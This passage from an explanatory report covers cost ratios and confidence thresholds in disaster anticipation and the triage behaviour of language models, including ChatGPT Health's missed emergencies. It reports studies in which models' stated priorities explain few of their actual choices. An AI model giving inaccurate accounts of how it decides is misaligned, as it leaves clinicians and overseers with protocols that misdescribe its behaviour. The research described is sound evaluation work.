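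Graded triggers make a scheme more complicated, which leads to the second trade-off. A trigger reduces a large body of forecast data to a decision to act or not, and much of the lost detail could have been useful. One respondent found that combining several measures of drought, such as a late start to the rains and low total rainfall, allowed a more flexible response. But an interviewee who worked with governments on disaster insurance said that officials didn't understand payouts based on modelled losses, and that this was a bigger obstacle than the extra errors a simpler method would make. If only a few specialists understand a trigger, other people have little reason to accept its failures.

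Simple systems also have drawbacks. De Boer and colleagues report that agencies keep their systems simple partly by choice and partly because they lack the data for more complex ones. In Mozambique in 2021, the combined effects of two previous cyclones and COVID-19 derailed the actions that agencies had planned for Cyclone Eloise. A plan for one cyclone at a time had no good way to allow for people still recovering from the last one.

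Thompson and Gibbins consider handing some of the complexity to a model that would use the full range of forecasts, weigh the costs and benefits, and return specific advice, such as where to place supplies along the possible paths of a hurricane. They warn that this would shift power from human decision makers to a model that may lack information about the local situation and may not be able to take responsibility for the result. It would also put the cost ratio inside the software, where an official in the river district would be even less likely to find it than in a trigger of 75%.

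The third trade-off is between judgement and rules. The Start Fund relies on a committee, which can consider a recent conflict or the amount of money left. It has released aid ahead of a disease outbreak in Madagascar and a rise in cross-border displacement in Costa Rica, neither of which fits a weather trigger. Committees can be slow, though, and their members may treat similar cases differently. A fixed trigger is faster and more consistent, but it can't respond to anything its designers left out.

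How a fund is financed often determines how certain a forecast must be before anyone acts on it, and can determine how much room there is for judgement. Start Ready, for example, can buy reinsurance against a year in which payments exhaust the fund because it uses fixed triggers. A reinsurer needs to estimate the risk in advance and write the conditions into a contract, which is very difficult if a committee decides each payment case by case.

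### Funders and field staff

| | Priorities | Effect of a single false alarm or missed event |
|---|---|---|
| Funders and insurers | Confidence, accuracy, consistency | Small, because they can spread the risk over many events |
| Field staff and communities | Lead time, simplicity, adaptability | Large, because they live with the outcome |

The table gives Thompson and Gibbins's account of how the two groups weigh the trade-offs. Suppose a fund pays £1 million for each alert at 75% and raises 40 alerts over several years. It spends £40 million whether or not floods follow, and it can expect about ten false alarms. If the probabilities are sound, the fund can budget for this quite accurately. But a village that received no help before a flood gains nothing from the fund's good average or from a successful evacuation somewhere else.

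A funder and a field officer who agree on every forecast may still want different triggers because they are accountable for different losses. National governments and large aid agencies often have both roles, so they have the same disagreement internally.

The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Only one survey respondent was a donor and only one was a beneficiary, while 14 worked on designing schemes. The table of interviewees' roles lists no donors or beneficiaries. The contrast rests more on reasoning about how each group experiences errors than on what the groups said. An individual funder may care a great deal about lead time, and a field officer who has to face villagers after a false alarm may want more confidence.

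### When the probability itself is wrong

*Basis risk* is the possibility that the help people receive won't match what they expected or needed. Thompson and Gibbins divide it into two types. In Type I, the forecast probability was sound but the less likely outcome occurred, as when no flood follows a forecast of 75%. In Type II, the probability was wrong, for example if the system gives 75% in situations where floods follow only half the time.

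A single false alarm looks the same in both cases. Even several may reveal little. If the 75% forecasts are sound, there is a 26% chance of two or more false alarms in the first four alerts. If the true chance of a flood is 50%, that rises to 69%. An agency that has had two false alarms in four has some reason to suspect its forecasts, but it could easily abandon a good system or keep a bad one. (Checking probabilities properly takes many events.)

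The distinction also affects funders and field staff differently. A fund can absorb Type I errors through its other payments, but a systematically wrong model could bankrupt it. Funders manage this risk partly by writing short contracts, which let them update the model before renewing. Field staff are less likely to notice that a model is wrong, because its mistakes look to them like ordinary forecast errors.

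African Risk Capacity's drought insurance scheme failed to trigger in Malawi in 2016, which Thompson and Gibbins connect with inappropriate data about which crops farmers had planted. Lowering the trigger might have released the money, but it would have changed the scheme's priorities and left the factual error hidden. One interviewee similarly adjusted thresholds until a scheme paid out about as often as intended, which doesn't ensure that it pays out for the right disasters.

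According to the interviews and survey, agencies don't routinely test forecasts on the quantity that matters for their decision, and many have no research staff to do so. Instead, they tend to choose forecasts that are available and come from a provider with a good reputation.

When a large payment depends on one measurement, the measurement itself can become contentious. A catastrophe bond for Mexico paid nothing after Hurricane Odile in 2014 and a reduced amount after Hurricane Patricia in 2015. Both times, unofficial readings by a hurricane chaser significantly influenced the final estimate of the storm's central pressure. A forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center told a journalist that he had avoided looking at the bonds' payment rules so that he could judge the weather data "without knowing what any financial consequences might be". He was keeping the values at stake in the decision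 out of his estimate of the facts, and he needed no special software to do it.

### Choosing between models that disagree

Because a forecast probability can be wrong, it is important to know how well the evidence supports it. Forecasters often use an *ensemble*, a set of models or model runs that differ in their assumptions or starting conditions. An average flood probability of 8% is fairly informative if every model puts the chance between 7% and 9%, but the average may also be 8% when the models range from 4% to 17%, in which case it hides a serious disagreement. The ordinary action threshold leads to the same decision in both cases.

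Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, describe an alternative called the confidence approach, which they adapted from work by the decision theorist Brian Hill and developed with insurers who use ensembles of hurricane models. They argue that averages work well when uncertainty is small and there is plenty of data for weighting the models. But the standard record of hurricanes that struck the US Atlantic coast contains only about 300 storms, a third of them major. Insurers who distrusted the average told the researchers that they multiplied it by a safety factor but had no principled way to choose one.

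Suppose five models forecast the chance of a severe flood in the river district. Experts have ranked them from A, the most trusted, to E. Model A gives 5%, B gives 6%, C gives 4%, D gives 8% and E gives 17%, for an average of 8%. Both officials now accept the earlier figures, that evacuating costs £1 million and an unprepared flood costs £11 million, so they share an evacuation threshold of 9%.

The officials first build *nested sets*, in which each wider range of probabilities contains the narrower ones. They start with A's forecast of 5%, widen it to 4–6% to include B and C, and then to 4–17% to include D and E. They can't be more confident in a narrow range than in a wider one that contains it, so they label the three ranges low, medium and high confidence, from narrowest to widest. "High confidence" means that the true probability very likely lies within the range.

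Next, they rate the *stakes* from 0 to 1. Roussos and colleagues suggest basing this rating, for simplicity, on the worst possible outcome. Both officials rate this decision at 0.8. Each then applies a personal or institutional policy, called *cautiousness*, on how much confidence a decision of that importance requires. The treasurer demands high confidence only for stakes above 0.9, so he or she accepts medium confidence here. The safety officer demands high confidence for any decision with stakes above 0.7, including this one.

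The last step is to apply a decision rule. Roussos and colleagues illustrate the approach with *maxmin expected utility*, which picks the action whose worst expected result across the chosen range is best. Evacuation costs £1 million whatever the probability. Waiting is worst at the highest probability in the range, where its expected cost is that probability multiplied by £11 million.

| Confidence required | Models used | Range | Worst expected cost of waiting | Choice |
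|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A | 5% | £0.55 million | Wait |
| Medium | A, B, C | 4–6% | £0.66 million | Wait |
| High | A to E | 4–17% | £1.87 million | Evacuate |

The treasurer waits and the safety officer evacuates, although they have the same forecasts, the same ranking of the models and the same cost ratio. They disagree only about how much protection they want in case the most trusted models are wrong.

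Roussos and colleagues work through a similar calculation for a $100,000 insurance contract with ten models. The weighted average gave an annual hurricane chance of 0.72% and a minimum price of $5,720. An insurer who required medium confidence used a range of 0.68% to 0.76%, which gave a minimum price of $5,760. Doubling the average chance for safety, as a sceptical insurer might, gave $6,440. The example shows how the method can replace an arbitrary margin with one that depends on the spread of the models and the importance of the decision, but its numbers are invented, so it doesn't prove that the method saves money.

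One weakness of the method is that a single model can change the answer. Without model E, the widest range in the river district would be 4–8%, waiting would cost at most £0.88 million, and both officials would wait. Someone therefore has to decide whether to include E in the ensemble, which is mainly a question for scientists. In the insurance example, modellers distrusted one model because its developers had built it for another region, so the insurer redrew the confidence levels to avoid relying on it. Such adjustments are reasonable, but they also let a user who dislikes the answer change it.

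Maxmin is also a pessimistic rule, because it considers only the worst case in the range. Roussos and colleagues reply that users can offset this by demanding less confidence, or choose another rule. With a range of probabilities, maxmin can also give different answers depending on whether evacuation before a real flood is counted as costing £1 million or, as in the action-threshold formula, nothing. That choice made no difference with a single probability.

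Caution does not always favour action. Roussos and colleagues give the example of a £50 bet at even odds on a contestant whose chance of winning is between 30% and 50%. A cautious person declines the bet. An aid agency with one payment left might likewise hold it back when a storm is uncertain, while a safety officer facing an equally uncertain flood evacuates people. Calling a user "cautious" is therefore uninformative until someone specifies which outcome the user wants to avoid.

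### Cyclone Kenneth

Two of the method's developers have since used Cyclone Kenneth to test a tool based on this kind of reasoning. Kenneth struck northern Mozambique in April 2019, less than six weeks after Cyclone Idai devastated the centre of the country. It was the strongest cyclone to hit Mozambique in records going back to 1980. It killed an estimated 45 people and destroyed at least 2,500 homes.

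Emerton, Cloke and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency flood bulletins for Cyclones Idai and Kenneth*, reconstructed what the forecasts showed on each day.

| April 2019 | Forecasts and events |
|---|---|
| 18 | The European ensemble begins to suggest that a storm may form and hit Tanzania or northern Mozambique |
| 19 | The expected number of people exposed to river flooding begins to rise |
| 22 | Forecasts of the landfall location become much more accurate, and expected exposure rises fastest |
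| 23 | The storm strengthens and receives its name |
| 25 | Kenneth reaches land near Pemba in the evening |

Mozambique's weather service used coloured alerts: blue from 48 to 24 hours before landfall, yellow for less than 24 hours, and red for less than six. On that scale, the first alert for Kenneth would have come on the evening of 23 April, five days after the first signs of the storm in the ensemble forecast. The colours showed only how soon the storm would arrive, so officials could not tell from them whether the models agreed or how likely severe flooding was.

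Emerton and colleagues belonged to a team that supplied some of this missing information. At the request of the UN's humanitarian office, the team sent daily flood bulletins before Kenneth's landfall, with probabilities for individual rivers and estimates of how many people were at risk. The aid organisation Welthungerhilfe used the bulletins when it decided to send an assessment team to the Pemba area and considered stocks of hygiene kits, water filters and tarpaulins. The UK's development ministry reported that the bulletins helped others move equipment and release supplies. But a Red Cross coordinator in Mozambique began receiving them only after landfall, and the bulletins were only in English, although many national officials needed Portuguese. The Red Cross was also getting so much information that it had to appoint someone to filter it.

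In *Confidence-Sensitive Anticipatory Responses to Cyclone Kenneth*, Bradley, Frigg and Meltzer (2026) asked whether a better decision tool would have led to earlier action. Their Hazard Impact Tracker is meant to turn ensemble forecasts into alerts that reflect the user's tolerance for uncertainty. They compared the level and timing of the alerts it would have raised with the alerts issued and actions taken in 2019. They conclude that "even moderately uncertainty intolerant decision makers" could have acted earlier, which might have reduced the storm's impact considerably.

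The claim about timing is believable because the forecasts showed useful signs days before the first coloured alert. A tool that started from the ensemble instead of the countdown to landfall could have warned its users much earlier. The claim about impact is weaker. A summary of a talk by Frigg in Sant'Anna Magazine's *Cyclone Models and Anticipatory Action* (2026) stated that a user of such a tool *would* have acted earlier and so considerably reduced the impact. The later article's more cautious "could" and "potentially" fit the evidence better.

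An early alert helps only if people respond and the response works. In *Conflict, gender inequality and disasters*, Madigan describes how an official cycled across an island off northern Mozambique before Cyclone Kenneth, shouting warnings through a megaphone. Residents dismissed the warnings because two cyclones of that size in one season were unheard of. Early aid doesn't guarantee a measurable benefit. The Mozambique Red Cross gave household supplies to 855 people as tropical storm Ana approached in January 2022. Feinstein International Center's *Why anticipatory action in Mozambique had no statistical impact* reports that researchers compared recipients with similar people who received nothing and found no statistically significant difference in health or lost belongings. A study of that size could miss a modest benefit, but its results don't justify assuming a large one.

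The bigger problem is that the study covers only one storm, Kenneth, which the researchers chose knowing that it had struck. A tool that raised its highest alert for every disturbance in the south-west Indian Ocean would also have beaten the historical response to Kenneth. That season had 18 tropical systems, and Emerton and colleagues describe only three that hit Mozambique. The tool's usefulness depends partly on how it would have treated the other systems, and a study of Kenneth alone can't show how many false alarms it would have raised.

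Kenneth was also unusually easy to forecast. Three days ahead, the European forecasts misplaced its centre by about 100 kilometres on average, compared with about 200 for Idai and for 35 other recent cyclones in the region. When models agree early, a tool that alerts only at high confidence can still do so early. Idai would be a harder test, because the estimated chance of severe flooding on two of its main rivers fell from about 40% to about 20% just before landfall. The models showed the storm continuing west, but it stalled and the rain lasted for days. A user who had set a trigger at 30% and allowed cancellations might have stood down just before the storm hit.

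Emerton and colleagues caution against judging a forecasting system by one event. For a more rigorous test, researchers could fix the tool's settings first, run it on every storm over many seasons, and count the missed events and false alarms for users with different levels of caution. Because severe cyclones are rare, they could add simulated storms. Climate Centre's *Scenario planning for anticipatory action in Madagascar* describes a related exercise for the Malagasy Red Cross that used datasets of cyclone risk to build scenarios for its emergency plans. Scenarios can show whether a plan would work in a storm unlike the last one, but not how often the real forecasts would be wrong.

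### Caution as a third entry

Bradley and colleagues' phrase "even moderately uncertainty intolerant" suggests that a user who dislikes uncertainty would normally wait for better evidence before raising an alert. In the river district, however, the official who demanded more confidence was the one who evacuated. Both are defensible value judgments. Evacuating protects people if the model underestimates the danger, while waiting protects a limited budget and the public's trust if the model exaggerates it.

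A forecast cannot determine which attitude to uncertainty is right, so the required level of confidence is a value judgment, like the cost ratio. Roussos and colleagues treat it as a subjective feature of the decision maker, and suggest that governments might settle it through public and political debate. They also argue that many rival methods fail to separate the uncertainty people face from their attitude to it. A system makes this mistake if it picks the most alarming model without disclosing the choice, then reports a 17% chance of a flood. The treasurer would take the number for a scientific finding, although it partly reflects someone else's decision to be cautious.

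A report to the two officials therefore needs to state how cautious its advice is, alongside the probability and the cost ratio. It could give the probability range as 4–6% for the three most trusted models and 4–17% for all five. At a cost ratio of ten, it could then advise waiting if the district is content to rely on those three models, and evacuating if it wants protection against all five. The treasurer and the safety officer would still disagree, but they would know that another rain gauge might help them decide whether to believe model E, and that they must decide for themselves how much protection they want against being wrong.

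## What priorities does a language model apply when nobody states any?

A language model's *default priorities* are the cost ratio that its choices imply when nobody gives it one. Most of the evidence about them comes from *triage*, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, and much of it goes back to one test of a consumer product.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 to give the public guidance on their health, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it between 9 and 11 January for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results, which made 60 vignettes. In each vignette they varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down or exaggerated the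 symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble reaching care. The 16 combinations produced 960 prompts.

For each prompt, the tool had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had independently chosen the correct answers. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

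The tool *under-triaged* 33 of the 64 clear emergencies (52%), meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Each time, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the doctors would have accepted either that advice or the emergency department, it chose the slower option 73% of the time.

The tool's written explanations suggest that it often detected the danger. Its response to one asthma patient described a raised carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In another case, it identified early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but advised against going straight to hospital. That advice could reflect a priority on avoiding hospital visits, but Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the tool made a factual mistake by confusing ketoacidosis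 with ordinary high blood sugar. The explanations can't settle which it was, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

### Asking for the probability and the decision separately

In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues used the same vignettes to separate the two possibilities. They asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or any later decision. In a separate conversation, they asked it whether the same patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. Keeping the conversations apart prevented the model from adjusting its probability to justify a recommendation it had already made.

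Suppose a model puts five patients' chances of needing emergency care at 3%, 8%, 15%, 40% and 90%, and refers only the last three. Its referral threshold lies between 8% and 15%. A threshold of $p^{*}$ treats a missed emergency as $(1-p^{*})/p^{*}$ times as bad as a needless visit, so this model behaves as if a missed emergency were between about 6 and 11.5 times as bad.

Real choices are less tidy, because a model may refer one patient at 12% and not another at 14%. Yamin and colleagues therefore fitted a curve in which the chance of a referral rises smoothly with the stated probability. With $c_F$ for the cost of a needless visit and $c_M$ for the cost of a missed emergency, a standard version for two options is

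$$\Pr(\text{refer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-p)c_F - p\,c_M}}$$

The curve passes through one half at the action threshold. Doubling both costs leaves that point unchanged but makes the switch from "no" to "yes" more abrupt. The ratio of the costs therefore describes the priorities, and their absolute size reflects how consistent the choices are.

The researchers tested six models at three reasoning settings each, ranging from little or no reasoning before the answer to a great deal. The models were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. In nearly all of the 18 configurations, a single threshold reproduced 80% to 100% of the choices.

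### How the models compared

Yamin and colleagues compared the models' answers with the doctors' on 576 of the 960 cases, leaving out the 384 in which the doctors were torn between the emergency department and a doctor's visit within two days. The remaining cases were all 64 clear emergencies and 512 non-emergencies.

| | Emergencies caught | False alarms among non-emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | about 10% |
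| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 | 94–100% | 12–28% |

All the models in this comparison ranked patients well, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99 for their probabilities. They included GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health. Yamin and colleagues concluded that the models differed mostly in their priorities and much less in their ability to recognise an emergency.

The difference matters to anyone who thinks missed emergencies are much worse than needless visits. In the least favourable combination of figures in the table's second row, a model catches 94% of emergencies but raises false alarms in 28% of the other cases. It would miss 4 emergencies and send 143 people to hospital needlessly, compared with 33 and about 50 for ChatGPT Health. That is 29 fewer missed emergencies and about 93 more needless visits, which is a better result if a missed emergency is more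 than about three times as bad as a needless visit.

Some false alarms are also less harmful than others. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, nearly all of the tool's false alarms involved patients for whom the doctors would have accepted a visit within 24 to 48 hours. Sending these patients to hospital a day early does less harm than sending someone with a sore throat, but a single cost ratio gives both mistakes the same weight.

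The larger set of 1,248 cases restored the borderline ones and added four textbook emergencies and five cases of suicidal thoughts, each in many variants. It counted 640 cases as emergencies. The tool caught 42% of these, with a false alarm rate of 8%, and the models' AUC with high reasoning fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. However, the doctors had accepted a slower response in 448 of the 640 cases. Labelling these as emergencies treats the cautious side of a dispute about what to do as a fact, so the lower catch rate doesn't purely measure how well the tool recognises danger.

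The researchers estimated each model's default priorities by comparing its choices only with its own probabilities, so they used all 1,248 cases without the doctors' labels. By default, the models placed moderate to strong weight on avoiding missed emergencies. This weight differed between models and, within the same model, changed with the amount of reasoning. A hospital that switched its model to a faster setting could therefore change its referral policy without intending to.

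### What happens when someone states a cost ratio?

Yamin and colleagues then told the models how to weigh the errors. One prompt set a penalty of 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for a needless visit, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected penalty. Across seven such prompts, the ratio of the first penalty to the second ranged from 1:100, which calls for a referral only when an emergency is at least 99% likely, to 100:1, which calls for a referral when an emergency is at least 1% likely.

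| Configuration | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | Followed it closely across most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Also followed it |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models with minimal or no reasoning | Barely moved, and kept a strong weight on safety |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes |

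Stating the threshold itself, such as 9% instead of a ratio of ten, produced similar results. The inability to convert a ratio into a threshold was therefore not the only reason the weaker configurations failed.

A muted response isn't always harmful. To follow a ratio of 1:100, a model would have to keep a patient away from hospital even when an emergency is 95% likely, and few clinics would want that. But a clinic with good reason to change its ratio from five to ten needs to know whether its model will adjust, and only a test on its own cases can show that. Yamin and colleagues similarly recommend testing models at many cost ratios, because a model that does badly with its default priorities may do well once someone states the priorities, while another may look safe only because its defaults happen to match the tester's.

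### Setting the threshold from local cases

Most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which doctors at a hospital review a modest number of local cases and decide how heavily to weight one type of error relative to the other. A program then finds the cut-off that would have produced the lowest weighted total of errors.

The following numbers are invented. A model has assessed 200 patients, and doctors have since established which of them were emergencies.

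| Model's stated probability | Patients | Emergencies | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 30% | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 50% | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 80% | 15 | 9 | 60% |

At a cost ratio of five, the action threshold is 17%. If the hospital applied that threshold to the model's stated probabilities, it would refer everyone at 30% or above, miss one emergency and raise 83 false alarms, for a total cost of 88. Referring only those at 50% or above would miss four emergencies and raise 26 false alarms, for a total of 46. Referring only those at 80% or above would bring the total to 51. The best cut-off therefore lies between 30% and 50%.

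The hospital could apply a 40% cut-off outside the model. It could also put the equivalent cost ratio, 1.5, in the prompt. That ratio would look much less cautious than the policy the doctors chose, but it would produce the referrals they wanted because this model's probabilities are too high.

The cut-off improves the decisions but leaves the probabilities wrong. A doctor who saw "50%" beside a patient's name would still overestimate the danger, and another program that used the number for a different purpose would start from an overestimate. No cut-off can separate an emergency from a minor complaint if the model gives both the same probability. The hospital would need to recheck the cut-off whenever the model or the mix of patients changed.

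Few local cases may be emergencies, which makes the result fragile. If doctors had counted four emergencies instead of five among the 25 patients at 50%, the best policy would have been to refer only those at 80%. A single disputed diagnosis can therefore change the treatment of a whole group. (Checking calibration raises further problems when the event is rare.)

### How much do priorities explain?

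Priorities don't account for all of ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies. Yamin and colleagues found that using GPT-5-mini's probabilities could have caught more emergencies at the same rate of false alarms. They suggest that ChatGPT Health may not follow one consistent set of priorities. If so, changing how it weighs missed emergencies against false alarms would recover only part of the shortfall.

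Their steering result supports this. When they told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in false alarms. A lower threshold alone would normally have caused more false alarms, so the prompt may also have made the model's choices more consistent with the probabilities.

The researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on the product itself because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its hidden instructions or safeguards. Of the configurations tested, GPT-5-mini with medium or high reasoning agreed most closely with the tool's published decisions, but this agreement doesn't show what caused them. The plain model also had a safety-weighted default, unlike the tool. Something in the product may have changed its behaviour,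 or the difference may arise because the researchers compared the plain model with its own probabilities but the tool with the doctors' answers.

Poor calibration can distort the recovered priorities, much as the doubled flood probabilities made the treasurer look more cautious. A model that refers everyone to whom it gives at least a 9% chance of an emergency implicitly treats a missed emergency as about ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, but it will still miss real emergencies if it gives them only a 5% chance. The method recovers how a model weighs errors given the probabilities it states, so judging how cautious the model is with actual patients also requires checking whether those probabilities are accurate.

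The tool's answers to minor complaints are also hard to explain with a single cost ratio. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it sent 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor, mostly for a visit within weeks, and none of them to the emergency department. It seems to have recommended ordinary appointments freely but emergency visits sparingly. It may have weighed the two kinds of visit differently, or it may have favoured the middle of a four-point scale, as the researchers suspect. The reanalysis couldn't distinguish these explanations because it only recorded whether each answer was "emergency department".

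The 64 emergencies were also not all independent, because they covered only two conditions, asthma and ketoacidosis. Each condition appeared with and without test results, and each of those versions had 16 variants. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. The tool sent all 128 textbook cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection to the emergency department, and including them would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. In the peer review of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, one reviewer objected that the variants had hardly affected the answers, so the researchers hadn't really tested the tool 960 times. The high AUC figures on the smaller set have the same limitation, because they show only that the models ranked two conditions above a limited list of others.

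OpenAI told Pulse, a British news site for doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the tool and that the company continually updates it. Newer models seem to vary in ability as well as priorities. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 responses from each of three models to questions about breathing problems, and reports under-triage in 4.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's responses, 9.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 13.3% of Grok 4.1's. ChatGPT-5.5 also had the lowest over-triage rate, at 5.3%, compared with 6.7% for Gemini and 7.3% for Grok. If the models differed only in their priorities, the one with the least under-triage should have had the most over-triage. The over-triage differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't suggest that ChatGPT-5.5 achieved its lower under-triage rate by being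 more cautious.

### The form of the answer

The most detailed reply to the ChatGPT Health study, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), concerns the format of the study's questions. The researchers gave six leading models one variant of each of the study's 60 vignettes and changed the wording and the form of the answer. The table shows the results for the four emergency vignettes.

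| Wording | Form of answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as scorers and turned each free-text answer into one of the four letters. Every answer they scored as under-triage got the letter for "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but many contained better advice than that. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or a check was impossible. The scorers often gave this advice the 24–48 hour letter. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the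 emergency department every time.

About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on information the model didn't have. Such conditional advice deals with the factual uncertainty before the choice, much as an official might send somebody to inspect an embankment before ordering an evacuation. When a test allows only one message, the plan must be scored without the patient's findings.

This weakens the idea that a model has one set of default priorities. If its answers imply a high cost ratio when it picks a lettered option and a lower one when it writes prose, the method is partly measuring the form of the answer. Yamin and colleagues asked for yes or no, while the original test offered four choices. "No" might mean staying at home, but under the third of the four choices the patient still sees a doctor within two days. Delaying care is usually less harmful than denying it, so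 a person with steady values could use different thresholds for the two questions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues don't show that the original failures came only from the format. The models they tested wrote a new answer each time, so the advice may have changed along with its scoring. They also couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. However, in their earlier experiment with different cases, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department for an asthma patient in 4 of 25 trials when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could write freely. The safest conclusion is that format matters and that its effect varies between models and cases.

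Their reply also questions the answers marked as correct. The doctor who checked the results did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. If either of the two most urgent answers counted as correct for the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate on the remaining emergencies would fall to 5 in 32, or 16%. The doctors may disagree about how ill the patient was or about how much risk justifies a hospital visit, and marking a single letter as correct can't show which.

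In a related study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small open models to detect whether emergency care was among the acceptable answers. While the models were processing the patient's story, the classifiers achieved an AUC between 0.95 and 1.00, whether the prompt asked for a letter or free text. The information was weaker just before the model chose a letter. This fits Yamin and colleagues' view that a model can recognise urgency and still recommend the wrong action. It doesn't show that choosing the action is a value judgement, because a model that handles multiple-choice questions badly would produce the same pattern.

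### Can a model report its own priorities?

Asking a model what cost ratio it uses would be simpler, but the answer may not match its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared each model's stated costs with those that best explained its choices in four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever or persistent crying in young children. The models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Their stated ratios of the cost of a missed illness to that of a false alarm were often exaggerated.

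| Model | Choices that fit its own stated costs | Choices that fit the recovered costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The recovered costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to these same decisions. Even so, GPT-5's own account of its priorities explained only a quarter of its decisions at the lowest reasoning setting. If a hospital asked the model for its priorities and wrote the answer into a protocol, the protocol would be a poor description of what the model does.

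Stating a cost ratio worked less reliably here than in the later triage study. The recovered ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but some fell short, others overshot and a minority moved the wrong way. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the better results in triage may reflect newer models, easier questions or the lack of an option to defer.

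A less obvious problem was that supplying a probability seemed to change the models' priorities. In some tasks, the models deferred almost every decision until the researchers added a probability to the prompt, then deferred less often, even when the same model had produced that number in another conversation. Their choices implied that they now treated deferring as worse relative to a wrong diagnosis, although nobody had said how bad either was.

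Yamin and colleagues tested whether this mattered for the results. They predicted how much a correct probability should improve each model's decisions if its priorities stayed the same. The predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements, −0.26. When the researchers instead used the priorities recovered after the change, the correlation rose to 0.75. A developer who adds a better flood forecast to a prompt therefore can't assume that only the factual side of the advice will change. The default priorities need measuring again with the forecast in place. (Yamin and colleagues have since tried to train models to keep beliefs and stakes apart.)

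### What one cost ratio leaves out

A cost ratio does not account for who suffers the errors. Suppose two triage systems each miss five emergencies and raise the same number of false alarms, but the first system's misses are spread across the city and the second system's are all in one district. Most people would object to the second system, yet both have the same total cost whatever the ratio is.

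In the original study, when patients with ketoacidosis supplied test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of eight white patients and four of eight Black patients. With so few responses, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Across all the clear cases that needed prompt care, Ramaswamy and colleagues found under-triage rates of 14% for white patients and 17% for Black patients, and couldn't rule out a difference of up to 14 percentage points. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) also test language models in emergency triage for biases that depend on combinations of sex and race. Developers need these checks alongside the cost ratio, because a model could follow the ratio on average while using different thresholds for different groups.

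People may also want to weigh things other than errors. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues built a set of 62 medical triage scenarios around six attributes of the person deciding, including fairness and moral desert, the idea that what people have done affects what they deserve. Two medics might agree on every probability and on how bad it would be to miss an emergency, yet disagree about whether to treat the person who caused a crash before the people hurt in it.

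When beds are scarce, a threshold can show that 12 patients should go to hospital, but not which of them should get the last bed. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that compare people two at a time for emergency care or housing support. A model sometimes puts the first person ahead of the second, the second ahead of the third, and the third ahead of the first. No fixed set of weights on people's needs could produce this circular ranking. A person's place in the queue then depends on how the software happens to resolve it.

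The researchers count these circles and measure how much the final ranking changes when they repeat the process. Of the three models they compared, Llama produced the fewest circles, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings. Neither measure can reveal consistent bias, because a model that always puts the same group last would pass both tests.

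## Can a model keep its estimate steady when the stakes change?

Learning what is at stake should change the threshold for acting but not the forecast. Suppose a model reads the rainfall and gauge data for the river district and puts the chance of a flood at 6%. An official gives it the same data again, adds that a missed flood is ten times as bad as a needless evacuation, and gets 12%. This is *belief distortion*, where the stated probability changes when someone mentions the stakes, even though the evidence is the same.

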